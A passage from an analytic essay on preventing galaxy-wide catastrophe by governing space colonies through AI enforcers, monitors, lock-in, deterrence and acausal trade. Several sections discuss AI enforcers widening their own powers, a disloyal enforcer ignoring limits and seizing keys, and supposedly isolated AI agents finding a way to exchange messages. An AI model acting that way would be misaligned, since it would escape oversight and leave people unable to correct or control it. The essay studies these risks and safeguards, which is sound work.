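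Stone asked whether somebody could trigger vacuum decay before anyone had time to respond to the alert. He thought the scheme would work if star systems could communicate almost instantly. Because they cannot, whoever responds to an alert has to be in the same colony. Watts accepted that monitoring might have to be very powerful and very local, which might make privacy hard to protect. He still hoped designers could understand an AI well enough to show that it could not do certain things. Settlers might then see it as a special-purpose tool of their own police, installed because other colonies would attack if they refused.

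Deletion would protect settlers from blackmail, and from later governments that change what counts as a crime. But a monitor can tell which information is irrelevant only if it can already recognise a plot. If settlers buy the parts for a weapon one at a time over twenty years, each purchase looks harmless, and the monitor will delete the early records before later purchases can reveal a pattern. Deletion also destroys evidence that could clear a suspect or help auditors around another star check the monitor's work. Keeping records of a few sensitive parts would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the list stayed short.

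Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a colony starts 100,000 technical projects a year, only one project in a century is a forbidden weapon, and the monitors wrongly flag one harmless project in 10,000. They will raise ten false alarms a year, or about a thousand for every real one. The police will have to enter the laboratory and check each time, so they will need the powers that the monitors lack. Giving those powers to the police instead of the monitors is an improvement if the settlers can control their police, but not if the police are protecting the people building the weapon.

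A lasting institution can also avoid deciding too much by allowing changes that people endorse, such as those made through voting or moral reflection, as Finnveden and colleagues do. People who have no idea what they want from the far future might still want to guarantee good conditions for later generations to work it out. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly aims for "viatopia", a state in which society can steer itself towards something truly good. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares this aim with that of the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which locked in a way of deliberating and left room for experiments. Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution that protects these conditions might need some of the same procedures as one that locks in specific values. Its designers would have to leave out whatever prevents progress.

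### How a ban on one weapon acquires new powers

The enforcer of a ban on machines that copy themselves and attack settlements might at first only inspect factories and dismantle such machines. The table shows what else it might do as settlers find ways around the ban.

| What happens in the colony | New power for the enforcer | What else the power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers assemble the parts in private workshops | Entering homes and workshops | Find forbidden books |
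| A finished design lets anyone build the machine in a week | Reading research and private files | Identify political opponents |
| A new AI produces designs that the enforcer cannot follow | Deciding which AI systems may run | Silence any AI adviser that criticises the rulers |
| Rich towns join forces and refuse inspections | Capping wealth and blocking alliances | Break up an opposition party |
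| A group prepares to leave for an unclaimed star | Controlling every launch | Trap people under a bad government |
| An argument convinces some enforcers that living machines are exempt | Suppressing arguments | Suppress moral criticism |

Every addition serves the original ban, and the founders could all have wanted nothing more than that ban. But the table is not a forecast. Finnveden and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI's stability would depend on which ideas it is exposed to, so the enforcer may never need to suppress arguments. They also think it fairly likely that an institution could operate without restricting ideas or ordinary technology.

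How many of these powers the enforcer needs depends mainly on how hard the forbidden thing is to make. The enforcer can spot a giant accelerator without entering anyone's home, but if anyone can build a self-replicating weapon in a garage, it has to watch every garage. A short list of bans can therefore require more intrusion than a long one, so founders who care about privacy should consider what enforcing each ban requires as well as the number of bans.

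An enforcer can have wider powers without having a wider goal. A perfectly loyal one could read every private file for a million years and act only on plans for the one banned weapon. The settlers would lose their privacy but could still choose their own religion. But these powers are dangerous because, like the methods that preserve the ban itself, they would work equally well for enforcing almost any other values. Anyone who seized the power to amend the rules could turn a narrow regime into a broad one without building anything new.

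MacAskill describes the broad version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power writes a constitution, which could be very complex, and aligns an AI to enforce it. Either the AI runs the country, or all military and police robots obey the constitution and consult the AI in unclear cases. The robots also watch for anyone who tries to build robots with other loyalties, so the design includes the power to suppress rivals from the start. Restarted copies of the original AI check versions that have learned since, much like the fresh judges in a colony. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, asking them what the US Constitution means and treating their answers as decisive.

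He also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who have secured their power for ten years can use that time to secure it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. In the same way, the world might first commit itself only to some minimal moral norms, and those could lead to a much more thorough lock-in.

Ten of these doubling periods would last 10,230 years in total. Whether the leaders could stay in power indefinitely depends on how fast their risk of losing it falls. If they face a 10 per cent risk in every period, they have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of staying in power indefinitely. An enforcer regime would start with a big advantage because its founders would design it from the outset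 to last thousands of years.

### Permanent mistakes and permanent rulers

Copies of Hamilton's and Madison's minds would have disagreed about what the Constitution allowed. In 1791 Hamilton wanted a national bank, and Madison argued that the Constitution did not permit one. Madison later changed his position and, as president, approved a second national bank in 1816, but a copy of his mind from 1791 would still object. Both men had also signed a constitution that prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. An AI that enforced their original intentions would have preserved their errors along with their insights.

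MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people. He cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, rather than because the older ones change their minds. If morality works the same way, people who could choose the values of their children and AI systems might end moral progress. A narrow regime would do less damage, because the settlers' morals could keep developing and only the enforcer's few rules would stay fixed.

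People have escaped tyrants by rebelling, calling in foreign armies, waiting for them to die or leaving. But an enforcer is too strong to overthrow, does not age and may control every launch, and foreign armies are light-years away. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He also thinks a future dictator might not need to watch his subjects, because he could have them designed to approve of him. MacAskill expects the results to be particularly bad because people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths.

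An enforcer with a narrow goal would not become such a dictator, but it might protect one. Suppose a human government takes control of a colony and the enforcer enforces only a ban on self-replicating weapons. It ignores the secret police because they break none of its rules. But when the government's opponents pool their resources or build a ship to escape, the enforcer stops them because they might threaten the ban. The founders could prevent this by telling the enforcer to protect the right to leave and to organise, but its rules would then be broader and harder to enforce.

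Stone considered suffering with no way out the worst possible outcome. He thought it would be morally better in some situations to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, and suggested that a galactic government might include a back door that allowed one if it failed to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. This would be extremely dangerous, because somebody would have to decide when the suffering was bad enough, and a group that wanted to destroy everything could forge the evidence or cause the suffering. With 100 billion settled systems, one wrong decision in any of them would kill everyone in the others. It would be far safer to give a way out to the victims alone, for example by letting neighbours send instructions that shut down the computers in which simulated minds are suffering. But those instructions could also be used as a weapon to shut down happy minds.

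### Whether somebody will lock in values anyway

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, asks why no ruler has managed to stop a society from changing. Besides the deaths of leaders, he lists generational turnover, events that governments cannot monitor or control, natural changes such as a shift in climate, and modern governments' wish to improve life. He expects technology to weaken all of these, including the wish to improve life, which might fade once there was little left to improve.

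Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change most likely to survive. The economist Robin Hanson had criticised his earlier writing on this point. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad, so rivalry might keep the world changing. Karnofsky replied that this rivalry might or might not last. It could end if the first country with advanced AI became far stronger than the rest, if the major powers divided the galaxy by agreement, or if settlements proved easier to defend than to attack.

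Lasting competition would not necessarily leave the future open either. Karnofsky takes Hanson's argument to imply that the population would grow until nearly everyone had to work constantly just to survive, and that the most aggressive and hard-working beings would fill the galaxy. Because this outcome would be predictable, Karnofsky distinguishes it from a future with real freedom and change, which people might have to protect by enforcing some diversity and even randomness.

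His argument suggests that if enforcers uphold a rule against war between colonies, rulers no longer have to fear invasion, and each can lock in whatever values they like at home. Hanson raised a related worry in his response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that central authorities strong enough to keep the future open, by limiting competition and protecting a long period of reflection, could cause lock-in themselves.

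A society that refuses to make any lasting rules can still end up locked in. Karnofsky points out that a society that opposes lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, while a government that favours lock-in could impose it indefinitely after only a few years in power. If a free society has a 1 per cent chance per century of falling to such a government, it has a 63 per cent chance of falling within 10,000 years.

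Supporters of lasting rules can therefore answer critics that somebody will lock in values sooner or later, and that it should not be a tyrant. Finnveden and colleagues agree that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. Locking in values might not require a war. According to *how to make the future better*, a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources in the Solar System, gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight, and outgrow its rivals.

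Anyone can use this argument. MacAskill notes that failing to lock in one's values can look reckless, since fascists might take over later, but a fascist could say the same about liberal democrats. The argument gives every faction a reason to hurry, so it cannot show that any one faction's values deserve to win. It better supports a rule that stops everybody, including those who wrote it, from imposing a complete set of values on the rest.

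It also leaves open when to act. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime built today would have a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious and permanent mistake, and that each century of study would halve that chance. Suppose also that in each century the founders wait, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody else locks in bad values. The decision then depends on how much another century of study would reduce the risk of a mistake, compared with the risk that somebody else acts first.

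| Centuries of waiting | Chance that somebody else locks in bad values first | Chance of a serious mistake in the regime | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.25% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| Without end | approaches 100% | the founders never build it | approaches 100% |

Waiting three centuries is best here, and refusing for ever is worst. If the chance of being too late were 10 per cent per century instead of 1, the founders should act immediately, because even one century of waiting would raise the total risk to 14.5 per cent. So the argument for acting first depends heavily on how close a rival lock-in is. MacAskill thinks it may be close. He sees a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capabilities) starts within ten years. Forethought's longer paper gives his estimate that the expected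 variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in.

The founders can also reduce what they lose by waiting. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution need not be perfectly stable at first. It could aim to last a few decades, learn from experience and extend its life gradually, deciding what to make permanent only after hundreds of years of reflection. MacAskill likewise thinks that countries may want treaties that AI enforces for a limited time. Temporary arrangements would suit the Solar System, where people could still correct the enforcer, but would be much harder to apply to a ship that had already left. MacAskill also expects rulers to reach lock-in escape velocity through a series of short extensions.

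### Limits on the enforcer's own authority

Founders who wanted to keep a regime narrow would write limits into the enforcer's rules. The enforcer would have to interpret those limits itself, because courts on Earth are too far away. Even a loyal enforcer might interpret them loosely, since almost any new power would help it prevent a catastrophe.

| Safeguard | How a generous interpretation defeats it | What would make it hold |
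|---|---|---|
| List of permitted powers | Anything useful for the ban counts as permitted | The enforcer lacks the equipment for anything else |
| Expiry dates | A permanent emergency postpones them | Equipment that stops unless settlers renew its authorisation |
| Protected right to amend | An unwelcome amendment is "contrary to the founders' purpose" | People outside the enforcer count the votes and hold the keys |
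| Separate bodies for watching, judging and force | Copies of one mind all accept the same interpretation | Different designs, with people among the judges |

The dispute about the bank shows how a list of powers can expand. The US Constitution does not list creating a bank among Congress's powers, but it lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for using the powers it does list. Hamilton argued that "necessary" meant little more than useful, and in 1819 the Supreme Court also rejected a strict reading. An enforcer allowed to make "necessary" inspections could similarly decide that this includes reading diaries. Founders could leave out such phrases, but a list that covered only the methods they had thought of would be useless against a new kind of weapon.

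Denying an enforcer equipment limits it more strongly than denying it permission. If it can detect radiation and waste heat but has no access to private computers, it cannot read a diary stored on one, however it interprets its rules. This design is close to what Watts hoped for. It suits bans on large machines but works badly for small ones, because the enforcer would have to look inside workshops to find weapons small enough to fit there.

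Expiry dates leave less to interpret. The US Constitution's clause protecting the import of slaves expired in 1808, and Congress banned the trade from 1 January that year, the first day it could. The founders of a colony could make the weapons ban permanent but let every added power lapse after fifty years unless the settlers renewed it. An enforcer that had started reading private files during a crisis would then have to justify the practice to people who had only learned about the crisis in history lessons. But the settlers might bargain over each renewal, or let a necessary power lapse because the danger seemed remote.

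A right to amend the rules is worth little if the voters are not free. They must be able to criticise the regime, so an enforcer that suppresses arguments to protect itself also damages the vote. If a ruler has designed most of the population to agree with him, a unanimous vote proves nothing. The founders would therefore have to protect open debate and limit how far anyone may fix the opinions of children and AI voters. Both protections make the regime broader, but they help keep it open to correction. MacAskill thinks any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to all do so. This is a reason to have many founders and divide the keys among them.

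If the bodies were separate, the watchers could report a suspicious factory but not condemn it, the judges could condemn it but would have no weapons, and the armed robots could move only on a signed verdict. No body could then widen the regime alone. But if all three consisted of duplicates of the founding copy, they might agree on every extension without conspiring, because they would find the same arguments convincing. Different designs would help, and so would human judges, who have to live under the powers they approve. Settlers on the panel may have friends in the factory, though, and letting them block a verdict would make the ban easier to break.

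Withholding equipment, setting fixed dates and giving keys to others can restrain a loyal enforcer that interprets its powers too broadly. Lists and statements of purpose restrain it much less. None of these would stop a disloyal enforcer, which could build the sensors it lacks, ignore the dates and seize the keys. The founders wanted the enforcer to be stronger than everybody else in the colony, and any physical restraint that could reliably stop it would also give rebels a way to disable it.

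The founders could treat the original weapons ban and its extensions differently. The enforcer could act alone against any weapon on the founders' list, using methods on a public list of those it had used before. Any new method would need the consent of a panel of settlers. Checking an action against a list takes much less interpretation than deciding whether it is necessary, so ordinary people could notice when the enforcer went too far. If a new kind of weapon appeared, the enforcer could stop work on it for thirty days while the panel decided. The panel might decide wrongly, and if the weapon threatened the whole galaxy, that one mistake could kill people far beyond the colony. Founders who find this risk unacceptable have to let the enforcer extend its own powers, and they can then no longer promise the settlers that the regime will stay narrow.

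## Restraint without a resident AI enforcer

Founders who do not want an armed AI in every colony could build settlements in which nobody can start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, or they could trust the colonies to restrain themselves and one another. Resource caps and alarm-only monitors would still require somebody in the colony strong enough to enforce the caps or respond to the alarms.

### Outposts without inhabitants

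Toby Ord suggested in the 2025 discussion that almost no settlement should be capable of destroying the galaxy. The simplest way to ensure this is to send no people. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone describes star systems where robots harvest energy for a later project or run computers that generate pure happiness, while every independent, powerful actor stays in the home system.

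On Ord's illustrative numbers, civilisation is safest with six inhabited planets, at a total risk of about 0.0007 per cent per century. A civilisation could therefore keep its people in six systems and send only machines to the other 100 billion. If the outposts failed independently, each would need a chance of starting a catastrophe below 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per century to keep the total risk from more than doubling. If they all ran the same simple program, the added risk would be at most the chance of a shared flaw, as with identical enforcers. This program would be much easier to check than an enforcer, since it would not have to understand settlers or interpret a weapons ban.

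This assumes that the task can stay fixed and that the machines' limits on copying themselves hold. It also leaves the outposts exposed to people, since a machine that only mines asteroids could not stop runaway settlers from landing and taking over a finished industrial base. If the founders armed the machine against intruders, it would have to decide who counts as an intruder.

Sending harvested hydrogen home at a tenth of light speed would use up roughly 70 per cent of the energy it could provide, because fusion turns about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy and accelerating it to that speed takes the equivalent of about 0.5 per cent. At a hundredth of light speed, the journey would use up less than 1 per cent of the fuel's energy, but a shipment from 100 light-years away would take 10,000 years. Using the energy on the spot avoids the loss, but then the founders have to decide in advance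 what it is for. If they choose computers that generate happiness, and the computers work, the outpost will have inhabitants, because someone there will feel that happiness.

Stone also considers leaving the stars alone. People once expected to mine Antarctica and divide it up, but later decided it was worth more as a place for wildlife and research. A wiser civilisation might change its mind about space in the same way, although he hopes it will settle the stars.

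### People in virtual worlds

Ord's list also includes people who live happily in virtual worlds and cannot affect anything outside them. Machines would maintain the computers. Stone thinks this could be close to the best possible future, partly because digital minds would need less energy than bodies. He mentions David Pearce's argument that digital minds cannot be conscious. If Pearce is right, the settlement would look like a civilisation but have no conscious inhabitants.

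The inhabitants could design a self-replicating weapon and even use it in a simulated war, but no robot outside would build it. The barrier would block every instruction to the outside machinery, whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to decide, as an enforcer must, whether the self-assembling mirror film is a weapon. The machines would also be dominant from the first day because they would run every factory.

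All this depends on the barrier holding. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, and people in a virtual world would have thousands of years to look for a gap. These residents might also need to report faults that only they can notice, and each request the machines act on would let them influence the outside slightly. A fixed menu of requests, such as "replace this memory unit", would be safer than free conversation. If some ideas are harmful enough to topple civilisations, as Stone fears, the machines would have to restrict messages to other colonies too.

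These machines amount to enforcers only if they have to judge people's conduct. A mining robot in an empty system is not an enforcer, because it has nobody to rule. The machines that run a virtual world have more power over people than any enforcer, since they can switch the inhabitants off. They also need most of the same engineering, including a sound founding copy, exact storage and protection from drift. But they do not judge anyone's conduct as long as they only replace chips and block instructions.

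That would change if someone inside began to torture other inhabitants. To stop it, the machines would have to look into the virtual world and decide what counts as torture. The founders can therefore either leave victims without help or turn the machines into enforcers after all.

Ord also mentioned settlements where people flourish with relatively simple technology. These would not stay harmless by themselves, because humanity went from the first farms to nuclear weapons in roughly 10,000 years. Keeping them harmless would require an enforcer with a very broad ban on invention.

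### Norms that neighbours uphold

Independent colonies could agree on a limit on the resources anyone may control, and join forces to contain a colony that exceeds it. Stone points out that this would be in their own interest, since it would stop any one colony from dominating the rest.

Game theory gives the idea some support. According to the folk theorem, which Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, take as their starting point, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation in an endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough. Distance determines how patient they have to be. Suppose a colony gains g a year by cheating until its neighbours act D years later, and then loses l a year for ever. If it values a benefit next year at β times the same benefit now, cheating does not pay when

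βᴰ > g / (g + l).

The table assumes that the yearly gain and loss are equal and that the neighbours send a fleet as soon as they see the offence.

| Distance and speed of the fleet | Delay | Cheating does not pay if the colony discounts the future by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years, half of light speed | 15 years | 4.5% a year |
| 5 light-years, a tenth of light speed | 55 years | 1.3% a year |
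| 50 light-years, half of light speed | 150 years | 0.46% a year |
| 50 light-years, a tenth of light speed | 550 years | 0.13% a year |

A government that discounted the future by 3 per cent a year would fear fast neighbours five light-years away, but not slow or distant ones.

The neighbours may also be unsure what they have seen, since a telescope can detect a power station's waste heat but not what the power is for. Capitaine and colleagues study a similar problem, in which players promise to choose their moves with certain probabilities but see only the moves themselves. Because a single odd move proves nothing, each player runs a continuing statistical test and switches permanently to punishment once the evidence is strong enough. One version of the test limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, but it deters only cheats who stick to a constant pattern. Another version,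 which examines moves in batches, deters every kind of cheating but cannot limit false punishments over the whole game. If each batch had a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, an innocent colony would have a 63 per cent chance within 1,000 batches of facing permanent punishment, which could mean war.

Stone's own objection is that a few civilisations that thought the limit foolish could combine their resources and make a catastrophe possible again, and that among billions of civilisations with different values this would probably happen often. If one colony in a billion broke the agreement each century, a galaxy of 100 billion colonies would have 100 offenders per century. Some might want everything to end, and no threat would deter them.

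Norms may differ from the start. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques*, modelled alien civilisations that arise at random places and times in a ring around the galaxy's centre. A civilisation joined an existing group only if the founder's signals could reach it before it became technologically advanced. Most settings produced several groups with separate customs. A single group formed only when civilisations lasted very long and arose close together in time, and one ancient civilisation was not enough to unite the rest. Human colonies would avoid this initial split because they would all leave home with the same rules. But Forgan adds that a group may discard its treaties as its membership changes or its circumstances become harder, and colonies may do the same.

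Neighbours could rely less on punishment if they could defend themselves. Stone suggests surrounding star systems with debris that would destroy incoming probes, but he knows of no good defence against vacuum decay. He also thinks a civilisation that spent 90 per cent of its resources on protection would be wasting them.

### If civilisations come to agree

Colonies would need little enforcement if they all came to agree on what matters. Stone thinks this may be one of the strongest reasons to worry less about galaxy-wide risks. If there are moral truths, advanced civilisations might discover them as they discover physics. Even if there are none, colonies might become alike because they face similar evolutionary pressures and strategic incentives, or because similar AI systems influence them.

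Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that most people with power are unlikely to both reach the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. With advanced technology, they could pursue their final goals directly and find that those differ. For example, someone who valued only pleasure might want minds in a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, while someone who valued satisfied preferences might think such lives were getting worse.

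People have also done little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from one spot. Whichever way they go, they are still close together after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles.

Moral truths, if they exist, would not be enough to ensure restraint either. People might find them so alien that they refuse to act on them, or they might avoid learning them in case doing so changes what they want. If there are no moral truths, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same answer.

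Agreement on avoiding catastrophe is a much weaker requirement, and Stone argues that it would be enough. People who value pleasure, people who value satisfying preferences, and followers of most religions all need the galaxy to survive to achieve anything in it. Forethought expects agreement on useful things to fade once people have as much of them as they can use, but people will need the galaxy to survive for as long as they have plans for it.

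Some people have no such plans. Stone thinks the most likely culprit is someone who wants to end immense suffering. That person may have reflected as carefully as anyone else, and one such person with the means to act would be enough.

Shared values also do not prevent accidents. Suppose 100 colonies consider the same fatal experiment, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 63 per cent, even though all of them want to avoid disaster.

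Colonies that still disagree about values might compromise. Forethought considers partial agreement combined with trade a more likely route to a very good future than full agreement. For example, one group could fill the Milky Way with ordinary good lives while another, which wanted as much happiness as possible, took all the other reachable galaxies, so each would get nearly everything it wanted. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that rivals with different values may expect more from a compromise than from a fight for everything. If two equal rivals fought over ten star systems and ruined two of them, each could expect four on average, compared with five if they divided the systems peacefully. But somebody still has to make sure that both sides keep the bargain.

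### Cooperation without communication

Suppose two colonies 1,000 light-years apart are each tempted to run a dangerous experiment. A message and reply would take 2,000 years, so each colony simulates the other in detail. Each finds that the other will hold back if it predicts that its counterpart will too, so both hold back. This is called acausal trade because the colonies cooperate without exchanging any signals.

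The predictions need not be perfect. Let c be what restraint costs a colony, b what the other's restraint is worth to it, and p the chance that the two make the same choice. Holding back has the higher expected value if pb − c > (1 − p)b, which simplifies to

p > (1 + c/b) / 2.

If restraint requires a sacrifice worth a tenth of its benefit, p only has to be above 55 per cent. But at 55 per cent, a colony that holds back still faces a 45 per cent chance that its partner does not. Accuracy high enough to make cooperation attractive can therefore be far too low to keep a galaxy safe.

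The calculation also requires each colony to treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. A colony that considered only the physical effects of its choice would run the experiment, because holding back could not affect what the other colony, 1,000 light-years away, is deciding now.

In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Sharmake suggested that acausal trade might fully replace the communication that empires have needed to suppress rebellions, in which case most galaxy-wide risks would be easy to avoid. Sharmake did not claim to know whether it could, and called this the biggest uncertainty in the argument.

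Stone was not sure anyone could trust acausal trade enough to stake a civilisation's survival on it. He could not imagine people practising it if they spread to other stars before they had superintelligence. He also saw a good argument that other civilisations would eliminate their rivals instead of trading with them. Sharmake replied that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe, and that superintelligence will probably arrive before interstellar settlement and leave rogue settlers little time to escape the parent civilisation's control. Sharmake thereby answers the worry about aliens but gives up much of the original claim, because a central power would again have to stop rogue settlers before they got away.

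Colonies that had developed separately for 10,000 years would be hard to simulate, and a colony that wanted nothing from the others would have no reason to trade. Identical minds could predict each other most reliably, so cooperation without communication might work best among enforcers that are copies of each other. Each could anticipate how the others would respond to a new danger, although a shared flaw could mislead them all.

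### Freedom, resources and assumptions

| Design | Freedom left to settlers | Resources given up | Main unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outposts without inhabitants | Nobody may settle there | Losses in transport, or a use fixed in advance | The machines keep to their task and nobody seizes them |
| Virtual worlds | Very wide inside, none outside | Few, unless digital minds cannot be conscious | The barrier holds and digital minds are conscious |
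| Norms between neighbours | Wide, within agreed limits | Telescopes, defences and possible wars | Almost nobody defects, and neighbours act in time |
| Moral convergence | Complete | Almost none | Every colony avoids the fatal choice, even by accident |
| Cooperation without communication | Complete | Computing power for simulations | Colonies predict one another accurately and accept the reasoning |
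| Resident enforcers | Wide under a narrow ban, if it stays narrow | A lasting share of each colony's capital | The AI stays loyal, sound and dominant for thousands of years |

Outposts are easier to reverse than the other designs. A civilisation unsure which assumption to trust can send machines first and people later, but it cannot easily call back a colony that has been growing for a thousand years. Until people follow, whoever commands the machines from home would own almost every star in the galaxy.
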